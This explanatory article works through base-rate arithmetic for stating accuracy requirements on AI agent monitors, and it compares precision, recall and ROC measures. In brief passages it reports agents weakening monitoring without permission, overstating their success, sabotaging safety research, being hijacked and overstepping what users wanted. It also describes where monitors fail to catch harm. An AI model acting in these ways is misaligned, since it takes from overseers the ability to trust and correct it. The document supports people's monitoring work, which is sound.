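# Stating accuracy requirements for AI monitors when harmful actions are rare

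## What an AI monitor does and how its errors are counted

An AI monitor is a model or program that reads an AI agent's activity and flags whatever it classifies as harmful. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. At each step it reads the conversation so far, writes text or calls a tool (a command line, a web browser, an email account), and receives the result. Agents can now work for hours or days without anyone watching, and developers use monitors to find the occasional step that deletes a database, leaks a password or undermines a safety experiment.

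A monitor errs when it misses harmful activity or flags harmless activity. Because nearly everything agents do is harmless, some familiar measures of accuracy are misleading, and a requirement for a monitor needs more than one percentage.

### What a monitor reads and what it produces

A monitor can read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or its internal activations. The simplest designs read actions. *HARDE* (2026), a paper on the software that surrounds and controls agents, gives the instructions for one such monitor, which is a language model. The monitor receives the user's request, the steps so far and the tool call the agent proposes next. It returns a verdict (allow or block), a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and a short reason. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, shows the monitor in its coding tool even less, only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, according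 to its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic strips out the agent's prose so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into a bad decision.

Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. A monitor that reads it may find an intention that the action alone would not reveal. In an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described monitors that read the chain of thought of agents working for most of its internal users.

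*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind uses activation probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. Running a probe takes little extra computation because the main model computes the activations anyway. However, probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones.

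Some systems use all of these inputs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes probes that run at every token (roughly, a word fragment) the model produces and pass anything worrying to slower automated investigators. The investigators examine tool actions, whatever reasoning is available and the full sequence of activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

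A monitor usually outputs a score, whatever its input, and raises a flag when the score reaches a threshold. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, specify a monitor by which part of the record it sees, when it gives a score, and how it computes that score. Their scores run from 1 to 10, and the operator picks the threshold. A lower threshold catches more harm but also flags more harmless activity, so an error rate means little unless the threshold is stated too. A monitor that answers only yes or no also has a threshold in effect, because the wording of its instructions affects how readily it flags activity.

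### What follows a flag

A blocking monitor judges an action before it runs. In Claude Code, a blocked action goes back to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code prompts the human user. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a stricter version that Anthropic built for its cybersecurity tests, in which a flag stops the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

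Other monitors pause the work instead. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that can pause a session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. For the most serious alerts in OpenAI's newer system, the company expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops guidance on AI, calls this general type of system "real-time failure detection". Such systems follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and either stop it or bring in a human.

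After-the-fact monitoring, also called offline or asynchronous monitoring, examines records of actions an AI has already taken. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement at AI companies, in which monitors flag suspicious transcripts and human reviewers judge whether the activity is concerning and decide how to respond. At Anthropic in April 2026, researchers read on the order of 50 trajectories a week.

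An offline monitor cannot prevent the action it catches, which is a serious problem for some harms. As Pramod and colleagues point out, nobody can recall stolen data. Anthropic relies on offline monitoring when the consequences are reversible, or when the damage is small compared with the value of learning that a model misbehaved. The tolerable number of false alarms depends on how much interruption the work can bear if the monitor blocks actions, and on how many transcripts people have time to read if it runs offline.

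### Actions, trajectories and deployments

A monitor's errors can be counted by action or by trajectory. An action is one step by an agent, such as a tool call, a command or a message. A trajectory is the sequence of actions in one task or session. A deployment is all use of a system over a stated period, such as one company's use of a coding agent over three months. The volume is the number of actions or trajectories in the deployment, and the prevalence, or base rate, is the share of them that are harmful.

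These units are partly conventions. When an agent joins several commands into a chain, Anthropic's monitor treats the chain as one action. OpenAI found that each step of a long session could look acceptable on its own while the steps together led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The prevalence of harm also depends on the unit. If one command in a session of 200 actions is harmful, then 0.5% of the actions are harmful, but the whole trajectory counts as harmful.

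Prevalence is usually much higher in a test than in use, because test designers need harmful examples and include many of them. Pramod and colleagues state that misuse is rare outside benchmarks like theirs, but in one part of their benchmark 582 of 1,165 trajectories are harmful, a prevalence of 50%.

### The four outcomes

Every case is either harmful or benign, and the monitor either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The table below uses invented counts for a test on 1,000 trajectories, of which 100 are harmful.

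| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives) | 9 (false positives) | 99 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 891 (true negatives) | 901 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All the basic measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of harmful cases that the monitor flags | 90 / 100 | 90% |
| Miss rate | Share of harmful cases that it does not flag (one minus recall) | 10 / 100 | 10% |
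| False-positive rate | Share of benign cases that it flags | 9 / 900 | 1% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are harmful | 90 / 99 | 90.9% |
| Accuracy | Share of all cases that it classifies correctly | (90 + 891) / 1,000 | 98.1% |

Recall is also called "true-positive rate", "sensitivity" or "detection rate", and the miss rate is also called "false-negative rate". The false-positive rate of 1% in this table is the share of benign trajectories that produce an alert. It is easily mistaken for the share of alerts that are false, which is about 9% (9 of 99).

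Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a real example of recall. The company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, a recall of 13.6%. The monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, a recall of 89%. Neither figure measures how many harmless commands the testers or the monitor would have stopped, which requires a separate test on benign activity.

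### Why accuracy fails

When harmful trajectories are rare, a useful monitor can have lower accuracy than one that never flags anything. Suppose that 10 trajectories in a million are harmful. A monitor that never flags anything classifies the other 999,990 correctly, so its accuracy is 99.999%, but its recall is zero. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the benign trajectories makes about 10,000 errors, nearly all of them false alarms, so its accuracy is about 99.0%.

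The reason is visible once accuracy is written as a weighted average:

accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false-positive rate)

At a prevalence of 10 in a million, recall has a weight of 0.00001 in accuracy, so a monitor that went from catching no harmful actions to catching all of them would raise its accuracy by a thousandth of a percentage point. Accuracy is a reasonable summary when harmful and benign cases are about equally common and missing a harmful action is about as bad as flagging a benign one, but neither condition holds for agents in ordinary use.

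### Which rates travel with the monitor

Recall uses only the harmful column of the table, and the false-positive rate uses only the benign column. Adding more benign trajectories of the same kind changes neither. Precision uses both columns, so it changes with prevalence.

If the same 100 harmful trajectories are placed among 100,000 trajectories instead of 1,000, the same monitor still flags 90 of them and 1% of the benign ones, but that 1% is now 999 trajectories. Precision drops from 91% to about 8%, while accuracy rises from 98.1% to 99.0%. Bayes' rule gives the general relation between precision and the share of harmful cases. A precision figure from a test set is therefore almost no guide to precision in use, unless the test had a realistic share of harmful cases. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, a popular average of precision and recall, and instead report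 recall with the false-positive rate held below 10%.

A monitor's recall and false-positive rate can differ a lot from one kind of traffic to another. Anthropic's coding monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, which were constructed for the test. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted. The second figure is imprecise because it rests on about nine misses, but Anthropic treats it as the more realistic one. Kramár and colleagues handle this variation by first listing four false-positive rates and five miss rates separately, each for a different type of input, such as long documents or conversations of several turns.

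In live use, nobody has labelled the cases in advance. Reviewers can calculate precision from the flagged row of the table, but they can't calculate recall because they don't see the harmful cases in the unflagged row. For this reason, developers plant synthetic attacks. The false-positive rate is easier to approximate. When harm is very rare, it nearly equals the flag rate, which is the share of all cases flagged, including any true positives. Anthropic reported that one of its offline monitors flagged 1.2% of the internal traffic it covered.

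### Requirements, and who needs them

A test score is the share of a given set of cases that a particular monitor flagged at a particular threshold. A requirement is a limit, set beforehand, that the monitor can fail to meet. For example, a requirement might be that "at the threshold in use, the monitor flags at least 95% of trajectories in which the agent sends credentials outside the company, and at most 0.1% of benign trajectories." This specifies the harm, the unit and both error rates, but it still needs a description of the traffic and of the evidence that would count as meeting it.

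Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives a fuller list of what a claim about a monitor must specify. The eight items include the behaviour the monitor is meant to predict, when its score is read relative to the action, the unit on which a false alarm takes up someone's time, and the data used to choose the threshold. One of Gao's experiments shows why such details matter. A probe had a high AUROC of 0.92, which means that a randomly chosen harmful case outscored a randomly chosen benign one about 92% of the time. But at the threshold Gao had fixed in advance to keep false alarms to 5%, the probe caught none of the 38 cases that contained harmful behaviour. Gao labels the evidence insufficient because the experiment had fewer than the 40 such cases required, but a shortfall of two cases is unlikely to explain why the probe missed all 38.

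A monitor's scores also don't determine whether it is accurate enough. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gives its monitor's recall as 91% on 187 synthetic trajectories. Whether 91% is enough depends on how many harmful trajectories the company expects and how many misses it can tolerate, and testing the monitor provides neither number. Anthropic similarly says that a monitor with the 17% miss rate it measured in Claude Code is a large improvement for users who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably a step back for users who had been checking every action carefully.

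Developers need an accuracy requirement to choose a threshold and decide whether an agent may run unattended. The people who review alerts need one because their workload depends largely on the permitted false-positive rate multiplied by the volume of monitored activity.

Outside evaluators also need a stated standard, but they often lack the figures to apply one. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, relied partly on non-public evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report. GovAI argues that outsiders cannot assess from published information how effective offline monitoring is at either Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged everything its employees had independently flagged, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the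 obvious cases.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and reduces severe risks from models covered by California's frontier AI law and the EU's AI Act, including some risks from models it uses only internally. A regulator comparing such documents across companies would also need error rates in the same units and for similar traffic.

Such requirements often become part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. For advanced AI, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes the aim as showing that the likelihood of a catastrophic outcome is below an acceptable threshold.

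Monitors matter most to what *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls a "control" argument. Such an argument starts from the assumption that the AI system can cause harm and relies on the measures that stop it from doing so. If a monitor is one of those measures, the argument depends on the monitor's miss rate.

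## How rarity and volume determine what an alert means

A monitor's precision is the probability that a flagged trajectory is harmful, given no other information about it. It can be very low even if the monitor rarely errs. OpenAI's developer guidance, *Misalignment monitoring*, therefore treats a flag as a reason to review an agent's actions and warns that a flag does not establish that the agent disobeyed. Prevalence, recall and the false-positive rate together determine precision.

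### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule turns the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags into the share of flagged cases that are harmful. It follows from counting. Among N trajectories, the number of true alerts is N × prevalence × recall, and the number of false alerts is N × (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both, and N cancels:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

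The same rule is easier to use with odds, which are the number of harmful cases per benign case. A prevalence of 20%, for example, means odds of 1 to 4. Dividing true alerts by false alerts gives:

odds that an alert is true = prior odds × (recall / false-positive rate)

The prior odds, prevalence / (1 − prevalence), are the odds of harm before seeing the monitor's output. The factor in brackets is called the likelihood ratio, and it is how many times as likely the monitor is to flag a harmful case as a benign one. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a likelihood ratio of 90, so each alert multiplies the odds of harm by 90. In the earlier test on 1,000 trajectories, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and an alert raises them to 10 to 1, which again gives a precision of 91%.

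### A million trajectories a day

Now suppose that a company's agents complete 1,000,000 trajectories a day, with 50 actions in each, and that 10 of the trajectories are harmful. The company uses the same monitor on whole trajectories, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. (If it monitored single actions instead, it would be looking for the same harm among 50 million of them.)

The monitor catches 9 of the 10 harmful trajectories. It also flags 1% of the 999,990 benign ones, which is about 10,000. Precision is therefore 9 / 10,009, or about 0.09%. The prior odds of harm are about 1 to 100,000, and multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 90 gives about 1 to 1,111. An alert makes harm about 90 times as probable as before, but more than 99.9% of alerts are still false.

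For half the alerts to be true, the monitor could produce only 9 false alerts a day. That requires a false-positive rate of 9 in a million, about 1,100 times lower than 1%. Even if the company accepted nine false alerts for every true one, the rate could be no higher than 81 in a million.

The table changes one input at a time. All counts are daily averages.

| Case | True alerts | False alerts | Misses | Precision |
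|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 9 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.09% |
| Recall 100% | 10 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.10% |
| Recall 45% | 4.5 | 10,000 | 5.5 | 0.045% |
| False-positive rate 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.9% |
| False-positive rate 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 1 | 47% |
| Prevalence 1 in a million | 0.9 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.009% |
| Prevalence 100 in a million | 90 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.9% |
| Volume 10 million, same prevalence | 90 | 100,000 | 10 | 0.09% |

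Perfect recall barely improves precision because recall was already 90%. The false-positive rate, however, can be cut tenfold several times, and each cut raises precision almost tenfold as long as false alerts still greatly outnumber true ones.

If volume grows and the mix of work stays the same, precision doesn't change, but both kinds of error grow in proportion. A company that expands a pilot tenfold will have ten times as many false alarms and ten times as many undetected harmful trajectories. Even at the starting volume, one miss a day adds up to 365 a year. If instead the extra volume is all routine work and the number of harmful trajectories stays at 10, prevalence falls to 1 in a million and precision falls to 0.009%.

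### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Computer security researchers encountered this problem decades ago. An intrusion detection system monitors records of computer or network activity and raises an alarm when the activity looks like an attack. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argues that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit what such a system can do. A longer version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring prevalence when judging what a positive result means. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

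Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, which would generate about 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, based on an earlier study of the traces that intrusions leave. Twenty records in a million is a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. He then grouped the records into 100,000 "events" of ten records each, with one event per intrusion, so the prevalence stayed the same.

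With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 events, about two-thirds of alarms would be real. Reducing recall to 70% would lower that share only to 58%. But at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the site would have 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, a precision of about 2%. Axelsson expected the security officer to ignore alarms that were so often false. He concluded that an effective system would need a false-positive rate below about 1 in 100,000 events. He also concluded that designers should judge the number of false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect to detect, not the number of benign events.

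In the 2000 version, Axelsson compared this target with published test results. Several detectors had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. The best of the others, including one that looked for known attack patterns, came close, but Axelsson doubted that the tests had included enough unfamiliar benign traffic to expose false alarms.

Axelsson's arithmetic is sound, but two of the inputs were judgements. He called his probabilities subjective, and he took the assumption that people would tolerate at most 50% false alarms from research on plant operators because there were no experiments on security staff. The exact target of 1 in 100,000 therefore deserves less weight than the general method.

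Recall still matters, because a monitor could meet a strict precision requirement by flagging one blatant case a year. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006) point out in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* that precision is highest when the false-positive rate goes to zero, even if recall goes to zero too. Measuring the share of unflagged cases that are benign does not guard against this. In the running example that share is 99.9999%, but it would be 99.999% even if the monitor flagged nothing.

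### The same calculation for AI monitors

Researchers have begun to apply this calculation to monitors of AI agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or anomalous agent behaviour. In test sets that contained both attacks and benign cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of each set, and no evaluation varied that share.

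The paper also reports its own tests of several detectors. One simple detector, which used the agent's choice of tools and features such as trajectory length, had an AUROC of 0.879. At its chosen threshold, it caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of benign trajectories, a likelihood ratio of only 4. If 2% of trajectories were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were attacks, its precision would be 0.4%.

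Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a language model to check whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. On recorded agent runs, the version using Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 88% of hijacked runs and 3.8% of benign ones. At a prevalence of 2%, its precision would be 32%. At the running example's prevalence of 10 in a million, the same rates would produce about 4,300 false alerts for every true one.

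High prevalence can also make a monitor look more accurate than it is. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports precision of 97% to 99% for detecting agent runs that fail at their task, but 144 of the 165 runs in the test had failed. A detector that flagged every run would have had a precision of 87%. The paper warns that most flags would be false at realistic failure rates.

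Some evaluations that aim for a realistic prevalence still assume that harm is fairly common. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can foresee an unethical action from the steps that lead up to it, recalculates precision at a prevalence of 8%. This is roughly the share of people's chatbot requests that are malicious, and the paper uses it only as the closest available proxy for how often models misbehave. A detector with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate has a precision of 44% at that prevalence, but only 0.009% at a prevalence of 10 in a million.

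The monitor in Claude Code has a much better likelihood ratio. Anthropic found that it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees, which the company counts as false positives. Combined with the 17% miss rate on real cases of overstepping, that gives a likelihood ratio of about 200. If about 1 in 200 of the actions it examined were dangerous, half of its blocks would be correct. If only 1 in 100,000 were dangerous, about 0.2% would be correct. Anthropic can tolerate low precision better than most because the agent usually needs only one retry after a false block.

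### Prevalence is uncertain and uneven

All these calculations treat prevalence as a single known number. Cárdenas and colleagues object that the likelihood of an attack is uncertain and can change while a system is running, so an evaluation based on a wrong estimate may be of little use.

A rough estimate of prevalence is enough to show that a monitor has a base-rate problem, although it is a poor basis for predicting precision to within a factor of two. In the running example, if the true prevalence were ten times higher or lower than assumed, precision would be about 0.9% or 0.009%, and nearly all alerts would be false in either case. For half the alerts to be true, about 1.1% of trajectories would have to be harmful, or 11,000 a day instead of 10.

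False-positive rates vary too, because some benign work looks more suspicious than the rest. The simple detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of ordinary benign trajectories but 39% of "hard negatives", benign trajectories that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the same 2% prevalence, its precision would be 11.7% if all the benign traffic were ordinary and 3.9% if all of it were hard. Estimating precision therefore requires a description of the benign traffic as well as the prevalence.

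Harm may also be concentrated in a recognisable part of the traffic. Suppose that half of the 10 harmful trajectories come from the 1% of tasks in which agents handle passwords. Those 10,000 tasks would produce about 100 false alerts and 4.5 true ones a day, a precision of 4.3%. Precision for the other 990,000 tasks would be 0.045%. The monitor has the same error rates in both groups, but an alert from the first is about 95 times as likely to be true. A company that knows where harm tends to occur can therefore learn more from its alerts without improving the monitor.

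### When harmful cases cluster

Average precision, the long-run share of alerts that are true, does not depend on whether cases are independent of one another. It is the same whether harmful trajectories come in bursts or steadily, but bursts change the precision on a given day and how much information a group of alerts provides.

Suppose the harmful trajectories in the running example all fall on one day in every hundred, with 1,000 on that day. Precision over the hundred days is still 0.09%, but on 99 of them every alert is false, while on the bad day about 900 of 10,890 alerts are true, a precision of 8%. That day's total would also be about 890 alerts higher than usual. If false alarms were independent, their daily number would typically vary by only about 100, so the company could notice the burst from the count alone, though not a steady 9 true alerts a day. In practice, false alarms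 probably also come in bursts, for example when a new tool triggers them, which would make a sudden rise in alerts harder to interpret.

Several alerts about the same account can be much stronger evidence than one. Suppose 1 account in 100,000 is misused, all trajectories on a misused account are harmful, and the monitor's errors are independent. Each alert on a different trajectory multiplies the odds of misuse by 90, so one alert raises them to about 1 to 1,111, a second to about 1 to 12, and a third to about 7 to 1, or a probability of 88%.

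However, false alarms from the same account may not be independent. A legitimate but unusual backup job might trigger the monitor every time it runs. If a benign account that has triggered one false alarm has a 50% chance of triggering another on its next trajectory, the second alert has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. The odds after two alerts are then about 1 to 617, hardly higher than after one. Developers would need to measure how often false alarms repeat within an account before relying on repeated alerts.

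Some intrusion detection research uses this kind of accumulation. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses rules for how long to wait before acting on an alarm about a user, given that few users are hackers. In its simulations, a simplified waiting rule did better than "m-strike" rules, which count alarms. Claude Code uses a simple count, calling in the user after three blocks in a row. Waiting is a poor choice when the first harmful action could do most of the damage.

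Clustering also affects what counts as a case. Axelsson chose ten records per intrusion partly because it made his estimates more conservative. He recognised that someone using a stolen identity might leave traces in many more records, and he thought a more detailed study would use different units for different kinds of intrusion.

### Unequal severity and separate kinds of harm

Precision counts every true alert equally, whether the monitor caught a deleted scratch file or a stolen credential. By contrast, the method in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) accounts for the costs of errors. Under this method, staff should respond to an alarm if the odds that it is real, multiplied by the cost of ignoring an intrusion, exceed the cost of responding to a false alarm.

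This weakens the claim that a system is useless if most of its alarms are false. When ignoring an intrusion costs 500 times as much as answering a false alarm, an alarm is worth answering even if only 0.2% of alarms are real. Ulvila and Gaffney apply the method to a simulated Air Force network with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions. The setting with the lowest expected cost for one of their detectors had a recall of 72% and a false-positive rate of 15 in 100,000. These rates imply a precision of about 24%, well below the 50% that Axelsson wanted.

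Suppose each alert in the running example costs $5 to check. Checking all of them costs about $50,000 a day, or roughly $5,600 for each harmful trajectory found. That is cheap if each discovery prevents a serious data theft and expensive if it prevents the loss of a draft. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise harm when they see it, catch it in time to prevent the damage, and are numerous enough to check 10,000 alerts a day. The last assumption in particular is often false.

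Precision also depends on how severe an outcome must be to count as harmful. Anthropic had a model grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions run under the automatic monitor, 2.4% did. These percentages are the flags' precision for serious unrequested harm, and they would be higher under a looser definition of harm.

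Prevalence can vary widely between kinds of harm. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe "monitor evasion", meaning that an agent weakened monitoring or review without permission, in 1.9% of sessions in a public dataset of coding transcripts. Agents severely overstated their success in 1.8%. At a prevalence of 1.9%, a monitor with the running example's error rates would have a precision of about 64%. Both estimates depend on the judges the researchers built to find such cases, and a judge with a false-positive rate of 1% would produce an estimate of about 1% even if no agent had misbehaved. Still, Axelsson's argument is much weaker for everyday misconduct like this than for harms that occur a few times in a million.

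Published prevalence figures for chatbots are also reported separately for each category, though they concern distress among users rather than harmful actions by agents. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For psychosis or mania, the estimate is only 0.01% of messages, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*.

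Alerts for a rarer harm can be more trustworthy than alerts for a more common one. Suppose that 8 of the 10 daily harmful trajectories involve deleting files without permission and 2 involve sending credentials outside the company, and that the monitor labels each alert with the harm it suspects. Agents often delete files legitimately, so 9,900 of the 10,000 false alerts might concern deletion and only 100 might concern credentials. With 90% recall for both harms, precision would be 0.07% for deletion alerts and 1.8% for credential alerts. The company could reasonably investigate every credential alert and only a sample of the deletion alerts.

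Adding a separate monitor for each harm increases the total number of false alarms. Ten monitors that each flag a different 1% of benign trajectories would together flag 10% of them, or about 100,000 a day.

Recall also needs to be measured separately for each kind of harm. Axelsson acknowledged that his model treated all intrusions alike, although some are harder to detect than others. If 9 of the 10 harmful trajectories are careless deletions and the tenth is deliberate sabotage, a monitor that catches every deletion but never catches sabotage has a recall of 90%.

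## Precision, recall and the choice of threshold when harm is very rare

In the running example, 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate hold at only one threshold, and the company has to choose among many.

### Thresholds and curves

Suppose that the scores of benign trajectories follow a bell curve, and that those of harmful ones follow a bell curve of the same width, centred about 3.6 standard deviations higher. One threshold then gives the error rates in the running example, and the error rates at any other threshold can be calculated. The table shows six thresholds, from lowest to highest, for a day with a million trajectories, 10 of them harmful.

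| False-positive rate | Recall | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 9.9 | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 90% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 7 | 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 46% | 4.6 | 100 | 4.4% |
| 0.001% | 26% | 2.6 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.0001% | 13% | 1.3 | 1 | 56% |

Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, but raising the threshold still generally lowers recall along with the false-positive rate. In this example, by the time the threshold is high enough for most alerts to be true, the monitor misses 87% of the harm. Lowering the false-positive rate while keeping recall at 90% requires a better monitor.

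The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the monitor flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall.

Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, proved that for a given test set a monitor's ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same information, because each point on one corresponds to a point on the other as long as recall is above zero. They also proved that if one classifier's ROC curve is nowhere below another's, the same is true of its precision-recall curve, and vice versa. Two monitors can therefore rank differently on the two plots only when their curves cross.

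A precision-recall curve is easier to draw wrongly than a ROC curve. Two points on a ROC curve can be joined with a straight line, because an operator can achieve any point on that line by choosing at random between the two thresholds. Precision doesn't change linearly with recall between thresholds, so the same method gives the wrong precision-recall curve. In an example from Davis and Goadrich with 433 positive cases and 56,164 negative ones, joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.50 under the precision-recall curve, when the correct area is 0.031.

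### What the areas measure

The AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, and it equals the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case higher than a random benign one. It is 0.5 for a monitor that scores at random and 1 for a perfect one. *Resolving power* (2023), a paper comparing such measures, explains that the area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision over all levels of recall.

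A random monitor's precision equals the prevalence. If a monitor flags 5% of trajectories at random, it flags about 5% of the harmful ones and 5% of the benign ones, so the flagged group has the same mix as the overall traffic. A random monitor's precision-recall curve is therefore a flat line at the height of the prevalence. At a prevalence of 10 in a million, a random monitor has an average precision of 0.00001. A monitor with an average precision of 0.01 would score a thousand times higher but still look very poor on the plot.

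This baseline is a useful check on published results. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting agents that go rogue, includes a pattern-matching detector that catches 86% of rogue cases but also flags 78% of benign ones. Its precision is 8.9%, hardly better than the 8.1% that flagging at random would give on the same test set. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of 0.59 for human auditors and calculate that about 1.6% of their flags would be correct at an assumed prevalence of 1%.

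The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) and the area under the precision-recall curve measure different things, so they can rank classifiers in opposite orders. Davis and Goadrich constructed an example in which two classifiers rank 20 positive cases and 2,000 negative ones. The first classifier puts over half of the positives very near the top, while the second's top-scoring cases are mostly negative. The second still has the higher AUROC, 0.875 compared with 0.813, but its area under the precision-recall curve is only 0.038, compared with 0.514 for the first.

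Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, found a similar reversal in real data. They tested programs that search genomes for a type of small RNA gene, using 111 genuine genes and 13,444 false candidates. The program with the highest AUROC, 0.886, had an average precision of 0.054, about half the 0.106 achieved by a program with an AUROC of only 0.772. They also showed by simulation why the ROC curve can mislead. When the classes were equal in size, one point on a simulated curve had 500 true positives and 160 false positives. With ten times as many negatives, the curve did not move, but false positives at that point rose to 1,600 and precision fell from about 75% to about 25%.

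The ranking of AI agent monitors can also reverse between AUROC and average precision at low prevalence. In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, AlignmentCheck running on an open Llama model had an AUROC of 0.856 on one benchmark, while a simple detector that used only features such as trajectory length had 0.830. When the researchers recalculated average precision for a prevalence of 2%, AlignmentCheck scored 0.089 and the simple detector 0.152.

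Results like these led many researchers to recommend the precision-recall curve whenever positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this curve is not generally better for comparing models. They show that the area under it can unduly favour improvements in groups where positives are more common. A monitor's score could therefore rise because it improved on the kinds of work where harm is already frequent, even if its detection elsewhere stayed poor. *Resolving power* adds that an empirical precision-recall curve is an imprecise estimate of the true one when samples are small and positives are rare.

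Both objections are sound, but they concern which area under the curve is better for comparing models. An operator runs a monitor at one threshold and has little use for an average over all thresholds. A requirement should therefore specify recall at the false-positive rate the operator intends to allow. Either area can still help developers choose which monitors to develop further.

### How a high AUROC can hide failure

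In the running example, even a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 false alerts a day, so most useful thresholds have lower rates. The range below 1 in 1,000 takes up a thousandth of the ROC plot's width and can contribute at most 0.001 to the AUROC.

Suppose a monitor gives 0.1% of benign trajectories higher scores than any harmful one, and otherwise separates the two groups perfectly. Its AUROC is 0.999, but it catches no harmful trajectories at any false-positive rate below 0.1%. The company would have to review 1,000 benign trajectories a day before reaching the first harmful one. This could easily happen if a small category of legitimate work, such as security testing, looks worse than real misconduct.

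Less extreme versions appear in published tests. Gao, whose probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of 38 harmful cases, also tested monitors that combined activations with visible text. One of them identified high-stakes inputs with an AUROC of 0.957, but it caught only 64% of them at a threshold set to keep false alarms below 5%. (The threshold was stricter than intended, and the actual rate of false alarms was 0.7%.)

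Gao also tried training a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request, optimizing only for false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A developer who selected probes by AUROC would therefore have rejected the one that worked better at that limit. However, a version trained for a 5% limit did worse than the original probe, so the method isn't dependable.

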